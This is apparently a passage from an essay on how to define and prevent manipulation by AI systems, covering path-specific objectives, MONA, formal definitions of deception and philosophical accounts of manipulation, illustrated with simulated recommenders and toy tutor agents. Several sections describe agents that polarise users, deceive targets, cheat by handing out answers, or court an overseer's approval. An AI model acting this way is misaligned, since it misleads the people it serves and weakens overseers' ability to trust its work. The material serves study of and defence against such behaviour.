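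A simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh suggests why caution might be needed. Their simulated users differed in how often they clicked on posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and they became keener on their own side whenever they saw posts from the other. A standard learning algorithm made 30 recommendations to each user. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter to estimate their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. It then showed them left-wing posts, which by then they clicked on more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

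Evans and Kasirzadeh built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is not evidence about how real users react. But repeated training runs still produced polarising policies, even though a crude policy that was not designed to polarise users collected a similar number of clicks. The existence of a harmless policy that gets almost as many clicks therefore does little to prevent training from producing a harmful one.

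### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* turns this caution into a training method. It starts by separating the delicate parts of the world from the rest. A state is delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable:

- Subtle means that it is hard to specify a good reward for the state.
- Manipulable means that deliberate action on the state can easily do harm.

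A person's political beliefs are the standard example of a subtle state. There may be no right way to rank them, or it may be unethical for a company to adopt a ranking. A state can also be subtle for more ordinary reasons. The law may forbid a trading program from deliberately influencing a market price, or a designer may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

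It isn't enough to leave the delicate state out of the reward, as the tutor's incentive on the student's belief shows.

The method therefore changes how training scores each action. The designer first picks a default action, $\bar{a}$, and works out how the delicate state $Z$ would develop if the agent took it. Training then scores any other action as if the delicate state had developed in that way, while everything else responds to the action as usual. For a single decision, the score of an action $a$ is, apart from a constant,

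$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\bar{a}}} \mid a\,].$$

The agent now maximises this quantity, which the definition of an instrumental control incentive compares with the ordinary expected reward. In the diagram for the new objective, no path runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, whatever numerical values the model uses, by Theorem 18 of Everitt and colleagues.

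Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate and training scores every action as if the person were still on the path, the short way earns nothing and the agent goes the long way round. The agent can still respond to where the person is, so it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident.

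To estimate how the delicate state would have developed by default, the designer can simulate a trustworthy policy, apply a rule for how the state usually changes, or assume that it stays as it is.

The frozen preference model, an earlier proposal by Everitt and colleagues, is a special case of the last option. The designer trains a separate model to predict what a user would click on given their original preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the predicted clicks. In the invented example of political and apolitical posts, a frozen model of the calm user leaves out the clicks that come from agitation. It predicts 2 clicks for the political post and 3 for the apolitical one, so the recommender shows the apolitical post. This works only if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks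 each post would get if the recommender offered it alone.

These objectives are generally hard to calculate. No experiment can produce a student who has had the lesson but still has the mind of someone who hasn't. As Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge, experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one time step, so a designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

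### What happens to the tutor

Suppose that the student's belief about fractions is delicate and the default is to do nothing. Without teaching, only students 1 to 4 have the right idea, so training scores every lesson as if those four had it and nobody else did. A brilliant lesson, a useless lesson and no lesson all earn 0.4, so teaching adds nothing to the score. The flatterer's compliments must also earn 0.4, because the two models match.

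A different default would not help. If the default were a standard lesson that left eight students with the right idea, every action would earn 0.8, including doing nothing. When the reward depends entirely on the belief, the default only sets the constant reward the agent receives.

The same thing would happen to the linear algebra scheduler. If training treated the learners' knowledge as fixed, only the penalty for assigning material would vary, and the best schedule would assign nothing.

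The result is worse if the tutor has another way to raise the score. Suppose it can give students the answer to the test question instead of a lesson. Four of the ten students would have answered correctly anyway, and three of the other six copy the answer down correctly without learning how to add fractions, so this earns 0.7. The ordinary reward favours teaching, which earns 0.8. Under the path-specific objective, teaching earns only 0.4 while giving away the answer still earns 0.7, so the tutor is rewarded more for cheating than for teaching.

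The designer could add knowledge of the answer to the delicate state, but there may be other shortcuts. The designer would then have to foresee and list each one, which managing incentives was meant to avoid.

### Who decides what is delicate

A defender of the method can reply that nobody has to treat knowledge of fractions as delicate. One half plus one third is five sixths, so it is easy to specify a reward for the right belief. Political beliefs have no such answer. The designer can therefore keep the tutor's incentive and remove the recommender's.

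This seems right in both cases, but it gives up the incentive-based criterion. The tutor still gains by changing beliefs and changes them intentionally. It is excused because of the label the designer gave the belief. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* lists the choice of label among the method's limitations and calls it a complicated ethical decision.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the value judgement is hidden in both this choice and the choice of default. Without a recommender, a user's views might have drifted left, right or to an extreme. "Without a recommender" is also unclear, since it could mean random posts, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

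Still, labelling a belief as delicate takes less judgement than ranking all the beliefs someone might hold. People who disagree about abortion can agree that no company should reward a machine for shifting opinion on it. Labelling those opinions as delicate rules out a reward for pushing them in either direction, and the designer doesn't need to know which way the machine would have pushed.

The harder cases lie between fractions and politics. One example is a tutor that prepares students for an exam on the First World War. The exam gives one mark for knowing the dates and one for an essay on which country was most responsible for the war, and the examiners favour a particular answer to the essay question. The tutor can give a balanced lesson, argue for the examiners' answer, or do nothing. The table shows the proportion of students who would earn each mark and the expected reward under three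 objectives.

| Lesson | Dates | Essay | Ordinary reward | Only view of responsibility delicate | All historical belief delicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Argues for the examiners' answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Under the ordinary reward, the tutor does best by arguing for the examiners' answer. If the designer treats all historical beliefs as delicate, the tutor has no reason to teach anything. But if the designer treats only students' views about who was responsible for the war as delicate, the tutor gives the balanced lesson, and most of its students learn the dates. This is the method at its best, because the designer did not have to decide who was to blame.

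If the essay instead asks whether the Holocaust happened, the lesson that argues for the examiners' answer is clearly better. A designer who labels the belief delicate because some people dispute it ends up with a tutor that gives both sides. The two exams have the same diagram, functions and probabilities, and differ only in whether the question is really open. The designer has to settle that before writing the objective, and people often disagree along political lines about which questions are open. So choosing which beliefs are delicate already requires much of the judgement that a definition of manipulation was supposed to supply.

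The label "subtle" also applies to a subject, whatever method the agent uses to change someone's mind about it. Whether a face cream works has a right answer, just as fractions do, so by the defender's reasoning the customer's belief about the cream is not subtle, and the flatterer also keeps its incentive to change that belief. The designer could reward only true beliefs about creams, but that would be a condition about truth rather than incentives.

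### Influence without an incentive

In the first history exam, the balanced lesson moves two students in ten towards the examiners' answer even when the tutor gains nothing by it, so removing an incentive does not remove influence. A delicate state must therefore meet a third condition, stability, before the method can make an agent safe. A state is stable if actions that are not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

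Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because influences already pull people in many directions, but they acknowledge that this is hard to prove.

In 2022 they tested their objectives on a simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues had designed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation were more likely to return, and users became more interested in any topic the system showed them. Every ten steps, the training process replaced the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best.

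With ordinary scoring, this process could favour recommenders that had made their users more predictable. The path-specific versions scored recommenders as if users' interests had developed by default, using each of the three estimates in turn. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, on the assumption that it is fine to win loyalty by giving good service.

Averaged over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before. Interests still drifted, and they did so somewhat even when the recommender chose topics at random, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender showed users the same topics more often, which made their interests drift faster whether or not it had an incentive to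 change them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt assumed this effect, as Krueger and colleagues had, so the simulation cannot show how much a real recommender would change its users. But it shows that an objective can work exactly as intended and still leave considerable influence in place.

People can also reintroduce an incentive through the way they select systems. Krueger and colleagues trained simple agents to maximise only their current reward, in a game where cooperating lost an agent half a point now and gained it a full point in the next round. With this training alone, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. When an outer process kept replacing the worst performers with copies of the best, they often did, especially in large populations. A company could similarly train its tutors on an objective that ignores what students believe, then choose which tutor to release by comparing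 exam results.

A more recent objective also limits how far ahead an agent looks. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains an agent on the immediate result of each action and on an overseer's approval of that action. The overseer considers the long-term consequences so that the agent has no reason to pursue them. The paper uses Theorem 18 of Everitt and colleagues to prove that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. A tutor trained this way would gain nothing from an exam at the end of term, but it could earn approval for clear and correct lessons, so it would have a reason to teach, unlike the tutor with the path-specific objective.

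However, a *MONA* agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval and the state immediately after its action. If a sale counts as an immediate result, a flatterer who makes the sale on the spot has the same incentive as before. The tutor would also gain by making its lessons look good to the overseer, so it would still have an incentive to influence someone's beliefs. And the overseer would have to decide which lessons deserve approval, presumably starting with whether they are true.

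## The case for adding a condition about truth

Whether a lesson is true is a separate question from incentives, so the incentive-based criterion may need a condition about truth. The tutor leaves students with correct ideas about fractions, while the persuader leaves people with a false idea about antibiotics. With this condition added, an agent would manipulate someone only if it has the incentive, acts on it intentionally, and leaves the person believing something false.

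### A formal definition of deception

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli define deception formally in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper from 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and use it to train agents. The setting is a causal influence diagram with two agents, each with its own decision and its own reward. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

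1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

"Intentionally causes" means roughly what it meant before. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. In this sense, someone carrying an umbrella believes that it will rain only if they would have left the umbrella at home had they learned that the day would be dry.

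In one of Sahbane and colleagues' examples, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The army knows whether it is strong and chooses to defend or retreat. The enemy sees that choice and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army earns 2 if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. Since the army is probably strong, the enemy does best to attack only if it retreats. A weak army therefore defends and earns 2, because if it retreated, the enemy would attack and it would earn 1.

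All three conditions hold for the weak army. If the enemy were going to hold off anyway, the army would retreat and earn 3, so it defends in order to stop the attack. The enemy acts as though it had seen a strong army and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. The army does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

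When the definition is applied to the tutor, the target's decision is the student's answer on the test. After the lesson, students 1 to 8 have a correct belief, so the tutor has not deceived them. Students 9 and 10 still have a false belief, but the tutor does not intentionally cause their wrong answers. The advocate's converts correctly believe that antibiotics do not cure colds. If its explanation irritates someone into believing the opposite, the advocate did not intend that either. The persuader, however, intentionally causes a false belief in four people out of ten. It does not hold that belief itself, since it would tell its frightening stories whatever the truth was.

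So the definition classifies each of these cases correctly. It also allows an agent to teach, which the path-specific objective did not. In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, the target bets on which of three numbers has come up, and only the signaller can see the number. The signaller usually earns reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. The target is better off following the signal, which is right at least nine times in ten even if the signaller lies whenever lying would earn it more reward.

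A path-specific objective removes the signal's influence on the bet during training, so the signaller has no way to earn reward and learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues compare this with "shielding", which starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a more rewarding one only after checking that the new policy deceives nobody in any possible setting. The shielded signaller learned to report the right number every time. They acknowledge that checking every setting might become intractable in larger problems, and their games have only one step. Still, the comparison shows that a designer can forbid deception without forbidding influence.

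### True statements that mislead

Suppose a man doesn't want his sister to fly to a wedding. He mentions several recent plane crashes, saying nothing false, and she cancels her ticket.

If his stories convince her that flying is more dangerous than driving, the definition can still count this as deception, because it concerns what the target believes and not what the signaller says. But the modeller has to ask what she believes about the relative danger, since she has no false belief about whether the crashes happened.

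But she may know that flying is safer than driving and still be unable to stop picturing the crashes. Further proof that flying is safe would then not change her decision, so by the behavioural test she does not believe that it is dangerous. Her brother has not deceived her, although it seems natural to say that he has manipulated her.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) set a stricter standard in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. They call a policy truthful about some variable if the target acts as though it had observed that variable. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to deceive if it influences the target, would not influence a target that could see the variable, and leaves the target acting differently than if it had seen the variable. This definition covers lies of omission and even denying people access to information that the agent itself lacks.

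The brother's selection of facts fails this standard if his sister would have flown after seeing the actual risk. The tutor can fail it too. Suppose the lesson doesn't get through to students 9 and 10, who would have answered correctly if they had seen the solution. The tutor influences the class only by conveying the solution, and these two students answer differently from how they would have if they had seen it. By this standard, the tutor therefore has an incentive to deceive, though it has only failed to get fractions across to two students. A standard this high may suit a safety-critical system, but it does not help separate teaching from manipulation.

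The targets in these games also respond as well as they can to the information they have, which real people don't always do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. The two figures contain the same information, so an ideal player would make the same decision either way. A surgeon who picks the more persuasive figure causes no false belief about the risk, and a model with ideal players can't represent what the surgeon gains by picking it.

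Some manipulation involves no misleading information. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. What he says may be true, and she can see what he is doing. A condition about truth would also fail to cover the flatterer if its face cream happens to work, since its customers would then have a true belief.

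The condition could cover attention and emotion as well as belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make a person's mental state fall short of an ideal. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. The brother makes his sister focus too much on crashes, and Mike arguably makes Janice feel too guilty.

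A formal model would then need a variable for how much attention a plane crash deserves and another for how guilty Janice ought to feel. Nobody can look up these values the way they can look up the sum of two fractions. Philosophers also disagree about whether the mental state must actually be faulty or the influencer must think it is. In Barnhill's story, Mike thinks extreme guilt is appropriate, so if his own standards are the ones that count, he has not manipulated his daughter.

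### What the influencer would do if the claim were false

The flatterer who sells a good cream would have said the same things about a useless one. That suggests a different condition, about whether the belief's truth makes any difference to the influencer rather than whether the belief is true.

Philosophers of education discussed a similar idea when trying to distinguish teaching from indoctrination. In the early 1970s, I. A. Snook proposed that teaching is indoctrination when the teacher intends pupils to believe something "regardless of the evidence". This applied to any subject, not only religious or political doctrines, so a teacher who deliberately taught that Melbourne is the capital of Australia would also be indoctrinating.

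"Regardless of the evidence" can describe the pupil or the teacher. The teacher may want pupils to keep believing the claim whatever evidence they meet later, which seems to be what Snook had in mind. Or the teacher may be willing to instil the claim whatever the evidence had shown. Either can be true without the other. A propagandist who switches doctrines whenever the government does might still argue for each in a way that leaves pupils free to change their minds. A scientist might teach only well-supported results but drill them in so firmly that pupils could never give them up.

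Brian Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, argues that the intention Snook requires is neither necessary nor sufficient for indoctrination. It isn't necessary because a teacher with a strong religious conviction may sincerely think all possible evidence supports it. She presents what she takes to be good reasons and doesn't intend to indoctrinate, but her authority and choice of material leave the pupils closed to contrary evidence. It isn't sufficient because an incompetent teacher may intend to indoctrinate pupils but fail because they see through the plan.

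Burtt prefers Thomas Green's approach. Green holds that indoctrination establishes beliefs that pupils hold "quite apart from their truth, their explanation, or their foundation in evidence". Although Green's wording mentions the teacher's aim, Burtt thinks the emphasis is on how the pupils end up holding their beliefs. Burtt was replying to Barbara Peterson, who objects that one can never be sure whether the teacher caused the pupils to believe in this way. Burtt answers that it is just as hard to be sure of a teacher's intentions.

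Klenk's account of manipulation resembles Snook's idea but concerns reasons instead of truth. On his view, someone acts manipulatively if they use a method to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. He calls this careless influence. The manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

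For Klenk, manipulators are careless about revealing reasons, whether or not good reasons exist. Parents may have excellent reasons for wanting a small child to wear a coat, and may care about those reasons on the child's behalf, but use whatever gets the coat on. Klenk counts this as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible. He doesn't want the word to imply a moral verdict. His account also covers Mike, who sees reasons for Janice to stay at home but chooses to make her feel guilty because that works.

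### Truth as a variable in the model

The influencer's side of Snook's phrase is easier to model. Let $V$ be 1 if some claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $B$ be 1 if the person ends up believing the claim and 0 if they end up believing its opposite. The agent observes $V$ before deciding what to argue for. Suppose that eight people in ten end up believing whichever side the agent argues for, and that if it says nothing, half believe the claim and half believe its opposite.

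A tutor with a correct answer key earns 1 when $B = V$. It argues for the claim if the claim is true and against it if it is false, and earns 0.8 either way. The advocate earns 1 when $B = 1$, so it argues for the claim in both cases and also earns 0.8. A third agent, the misleader, earns 1 when $B \neq V$, so it always argues for the false side.

Write $b(v)$ for the belief that the agent intentionally causes when the truth is $v$. Each agent changes the minds of three people in ten, and would do equally well by saying nothing if those three were going to end up with the desired belief anyway. So

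$$b_{\text{tutor}}(v) = v, \qquad b_{\text{advocate}}(v) = 1, \qquad b_{\text{misleader}}(v) = 1 - v.$$

Under the proposed test, the intended belief must match the truth, meaning that $b(v) = v$ whether the claim is true or false. The tutor passes, and the advocate and the misleader fail. The flatterer fails in the same way as the advocate, since it wants customers to believe the cream works whether or not it does. This is an improvement because the test separates the tutor from the flatterer, whose models matched without the variable for truth.

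Whether false claims are as easy to argue for as true ones is a question for experiments, but the advocate's result holds either way. If arguments for a false claim convinced only six people in ten, the advocate would still do better by making them than by staying silent.

However, the test cannot distinguish the advocate from a liar with the same reward. The two may even be the same assistant, if a company rewards it on Monday for convincing people of something true and on Tuesday for convincing them of something false. Its policy and intentions are the same on both days, and only $V$ has changed.

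The definition of deception does separate Monday from Tuesday, so it could be combined with the other condition. If influence is manipulative when it leaves a false belief *or* when the intended belief would have been the same whatever the truth was, the assistant manipulates people on both days. If both conditions are required, it manipulates them only on Tuesday, but then the flatterer who sells a good cream would not count as manipulative either. That flatterer and the advocate both earn 1 for a true belief, and both would have aimed at the same belief if it had been false, so their models still match when truth is included.

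### Why responding to the truth is not enough

One might hope to replace this test with the response incentive, which has an exact definition and a test that needs only the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable $V$ if there is some value $v$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random terms for which

$$D_v(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

where $D$ is the agent's decision and $D_v$ is the decision it would have made if $V$ had been set to $v$. There is a response incentive on $V$ if every optimal policy responds to it. To find out whether a diagram with a single decision admits one, first delete the arrows into the decision from any observation that could not help the agent to earn more. The diagram admits a response incentive on $V$ if and only if a directed path from $V$ to the decision remains.

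Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grades. A program that is given the school therefore has an incentive to respond to race, even though it is never given the applicant's race. The designer can remove this incentive by hiding the school from the program. In other cases a designer may want a response incentive, for example so that a system responds to whether somebody has pressed its shutdown button.

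The tutor has a response incentive on the truth. If each side is equally likely to be true, a tutor that always argued for the claim would earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.8. The advocate has no such incentive, because always arguing for the claim is its best policy. So far, checking for a response incentive gives the same results as testing whether the intended belief follows the truth.

But the misleader also has a response incentive. It can't reliably steer people away from the truth without information about it. If it ignored the truth, its average reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, just as the tutor's would.

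An agent can also respond to the truth without changing the belief it aims at. Suppose a forger, who earns the same reward as the advocate, can cite genuine studies when the claim is true but has to fabricate studies when it is false. If fabrication takes a little extra effort but is still worth it, every optimal policy cites genuine studies when the claim is true and fabricated ones when it is false. The forger's choice of evidence depends on the truth, but the forger wants people to believe the claim in either case.

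| Agent | Earns 1 when the person | Intended belief if the claim is true | Intended belief if it is false | Response incentive on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor with a correct key | Believes the truth | The claim | Its opposite | Yes |
| Advocate, or a liar with the same reward | Believes the claim | The claim | The claim | No |
| Forger | Believes the claim | The claim | The claim | Yes |
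| Misleader | Believes a falsehood | Its opposite | The claim | Yes |

No test of the unlabelled model could separate the tutor from the misleader, because swapping just the names of the two values of $V$ turns the misleader's model into the tutor's. The test of whether the intended belief follows the truth needs an extra label, which records that $B = 1$ is the belief that $V = 1$ makes true. This label is uncontroversial for a claim about fractions or antibiotics, but it has no obvious counterpart when a recommender changes someone's taste in films, because a taste is neither true nor false.

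### A wrong answer key

The tutor teaches the truth only when the key is correct, and keys contain mistakes. Suppose the test asks for the sum of one half and one third, and the key gives two fifths instead of five sixths. A tutor that earns reward only for matching the key will teach students that the answer is two fifths.

If the tutor trusts the key, this looks like an honest mistake. But a tutor that cares only about the score meets the definition of deception, even though it never noticed the misprint. It intentionally causes the students' answers, and they end up with a false belief. By the behavioural test, the tutor does not share that belief, because it would go on teaching two fifths even after seeing a proof that the answer was five sixths. A tutor that would have corrected the lesson on seeing the proof does believe the key, so it deceives nobody.

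The test of whether the intended belief follows the truth can be more lenient, provided that we apply it to the tutor's own model of the world, as the definition of intent already requires. A tutor that trusts the key thinks that the key would have been different if the right answer had been different. In its own model, the belief it intends follows the truth. Once it discovers the misprint, this is no longer so, and if it carries on teaching two fifths as the right answer it fails the test. By then it does seem closer to the persuader than to an honest teacher. (An honest teacher could tell the students that the answer is five sixths but that the examiner expects two fifths.)

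Using the agent's own model has a drawback, as Burtt's religious teacher shows. She is certain that her doctrine is true and that any evidence would confirm it. She may sincerely say that she would teach something else if the doctrine were false, and in her own model, the belief she intends to teach depends on what is true. The test therefore excuses her for the same reason it excuses a tutor with a misprinted answer key. One could require that her certainty depend on evidence, but the test would then have to cover how the agent formed its beliefs as well as what it intends.

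### A lawyer with a sound case

A defence lawyer has strong evidence that her client is innocent. She presents it clearly, and the jury acquits. Because her job is to argue for acquittal, she would have tried to convince the jury of her client's innocence even if the client had been guilty. She therefore fails the test, along with the advocate and the flatterer. Yet it would be odd to say that she manipulated the jury by showing it good evidence.

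Perhaps the test is too demanding and could require only that the agent never intend to cause a false belief. An advocate who would stay silent if they had no honest argument would then pass, and one who would invent studies would fail. But a lawyer with a guilty client usually doesn't stay silent. She looks for weaknesses in the prosecution's case, and may do so using only accurate statements.

It seems more relevant that the lawyer's success depends on the truth even though her aim does not. Suppose her arguments convince eight juries in ten when the client is innocent and three in ten when the client is guilty. The juries' beliefs then follow the truth to some extent, because the evidence is better when the client is innocent and juries can tell. A flatterer's compliments, by contrast, may sell a useless cream as easily as a good one. This difference lies in the method and the audience's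 response to it, and the lawyer's intentions don't reveal it.

Courts rely on lawyers who argue for one side whatever the truth. Neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer passes the truth test alone, but a jury that hears both may be more likely to reach the right verdict than a jury that hears one. People who build assistants to argue for a fixed position could perhaps defend them in the same way, if users knew what the assistants were for and also heard the other side. This defence doesn't work for an assistant that talks to someone with no opposing side present and whose reward the person doesn't know.

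### Correct answers without explanations

A tutor can also pass the test too easily. Suppose it has a correct answer key and tells students that one half plus one third is five sixths, without explaining why, and they believe it. If the right answer had been different, the tutor would have told them that answer instead. The belief it intends them to have always matches the truth, but the students don't know why the answer is right.

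This looks like indoctrination by Green's definition, because the students hold the belief apart from its explanation. It might also count as manipulation on Klenk's account, because the tutor doesn't care whether its method reveals reasons. Both labels seem harsh for a single answer. People learn the dates of battles and the boiling points of liquids by being told, and a reliable tutor's word is some reason to believe an answer.

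Burtt's view can explain both reactions. He thinks we should judge an extended relationship rather than a single act of teaching, and ask whether the teacher's conduct tends to give students a habit of holding beliefs without evidence. A tutor that gives one answer without explanation does little to form this habit, but one that gives only such answers for a year may do a lot. The one-lesson model can't represent this difference because it ends once the student has answered the question.

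A more troubling case is a truthful flatterer, a sales assistant rewarded only when the customer's belief about the cream is correct. If the cream works, the assistant flatters customers into believing in it, and if it doesn't, the assistant flatters them into doubting it. It always intends them to believe the truth and deceives nobody, but it still exploits their weakness for compliments. With suitable numbers, its model matches that of the tutor with the correct key, including the variable for truth and the label that connects truth with belief.

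So neither condition about truth is enough to show that influence is innocent. Some philosophers would instead ask whether the influence bypasses the person's reason.

### Whether a tutor who cares only about scores is innocent

The argument so far has assumed that the tutor manipulates nobody, but Klenk's account gives a reason to doubt this. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renames carelessness "indifference", because the old word suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. His test is whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the influencer's choice of method.

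Klenk discusses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician persuades voters with rational arguments only because she expects such arguments to win the election. She would have used slogans if they had worked better. Klenk reports a lingering sense that she is acting manipulatively even while her arguments are good. The tutor that cares only about scores is in the same position. It explains fractions because explaining raises scores, and would have done something else if that had raised them more.

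Suppose the tutor could also teach a rhyme that lets nine students in ten get the right answer but doesn't help anyone understand why it is right. A tutor who cares only about the score prefers the rhyme, which earns 0.9, to the lesson, which earns 0.8. The kind tutor, who earns an extra 0.5 for each student who understands, still gives the lesson, because it earns 1.2 and the rhyme earns 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The two tutors behave identically when the only alternative to the lesson is nothing, but adding the rhyme as an option shows that only the kind tutor chose the lesson partly because it gives students reasons.

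If Klenk is right, the tutor that cares only about scores is not a clear counterexample to the incentive-based criterion, because it is manipulative on his account as well as under the criterion. He doesn't have to say that its teaching is wrong, because on his account manipulation can be permissible. People may have mistaken their sense that the tutor does nothing wrong for a sense that it doesn't manipulate.

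This reply has some force, particularly for AI systems, whose circumstances can change quickly. A tutor that explains things only while it is rewarded for doing so could switch to teaching rhymes after a single change to the exam. But the reply fits the exam coach less well. His students can check each step of a correct explanation for themselves, so it seems more accurate to call him untrustworthy than manipulative.

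Klenk's own suggestion for applying his account may support this. As an initial idea, he proposes comparing the chosen method with the one that someone who wanted to reveal reasons would choose. If the only options are the lesson and nothing, such a person would also give the lesson, so the tutor passes the test. If the rhyme is also available and the tutor uses it, the tutor fails. This version of the condition concerns what the tutor did, whereas the version about explanation concerns why it did it, and the two give different results for the tutor who cares only about scores.

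The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who adopts a morally neutral definition of manipulation still has to explain why some manipulation is wrong and some is not. Klenk's account puts the tutor, the flatterer and the parent with the coat in one category, so someone who wants to prohibit only the flatterer needs a further distinction.

The category of manipulative systems could also become very large. Klenk thinks that a system can be manipulative without intending anything, if its function is to influence people and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain its output. The linear algebra scheduler chose its materials for their effect on a later test, so it seems to qualify, as does almost any system whose training rewards results. Klenk acknowledges that it "remains a key challenge" to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

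## The case for adding a condition about how the influence works

Klenk's account concerns why an influencer chose a method. A definition can also include a condition on the method itself and what it does to the person. The truthful flatterer leaves its customers with true beliefs, but by exploiting their weakness for compliments. With this condition added, an agent manipulates someone only if it has the incentive, acts on it intentionally, and succeeds by objectionable means.

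Under a condition about means, a teacher can still count as manipulating a student. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives the student more career options. If the teacher flattered the student into enrolling and then taught her well, the enrolment could count as manipulation and the lessons as teaching. The condition has to describe the objectionable means precisely to separate the two.

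### Influence that people do not notice

One proposed condition is that the influence must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, say that a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Someone who hears an argument or a threat, by contrast, usually knows what the speaker is doing.

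Good tutors often hide their methods too. Suppose a tutor uses spaced review, bringing fractions back after three days, then ten days, then a month, so that students remember them longer. The students know the tutor is trying to teach them, but most don't notice the schedule. They could ask a human tutor about it, but asking might not help with the linear algebra scheduler, which learned by trial and error which materials raise later scores and may have no explanation a learner could follow.

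*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* leaves open what a person must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. It could be how the system makes decisions, how its designers trained it, or that it is operating at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest roughly measuring covertness by how poorly people understand the system, which would make almost any AI tutor highly covert.

Susser and colleagues can reply that spaced review compensates for forgetting rather than exploiting it. They draw this distinction for "nudges", which are changes to how someone presents a choice. A nutrition label is open and helps people decide better. Putting healthy food at eye level works outside people's awareness and uses a bias, so they think it is plausibly manipulative, though it may still be justified. The reply works for spaced review, but it clears the tutor because the method compensates for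 a weakness, even though the method is still just as hidden.

Guilt trips cause the opposite problem. Mike makes Janice feel guilty about her trip to New York, and she can see what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) concludes that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that regulators also need to consider cases like guilt trips. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly.

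Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. Once the target knows the strategy, they can weigh it like any other influence, so strictly speaking the manipulation has not succeeded. This explanation doesn't fit Janice well, since she understands her father's strategy and cancels anyway.

Carroll and colleagues would classify Janice's case differently. They call influence persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person is aware of it but does not assent. But they also report a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, which would not cover Janice because she can still go to New York.

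Perhaps only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this idea to Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield, and objects that the nagging teenager's intention is clear. The idea would also class an exam coach as manipulative for letting his students think he enjoys their company, even if his explanations are the same as an honest coach's.

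Alan Strudler describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Spaced review doesn't count, because it works on students who know the schedule. Flattering a customer can count, because a customer who sees the purpose of a compliment may discount it. This is a better test, but it still misclassifies some cases. A tutor may pretend not to know an answer so that a student will work it out, which is ordinary good teaching even though it fails if the student sees through the pretence. The test also misses Mike's guilt trip, which works even though its target can see what he is doing.

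### Whether the student agreed to be taught

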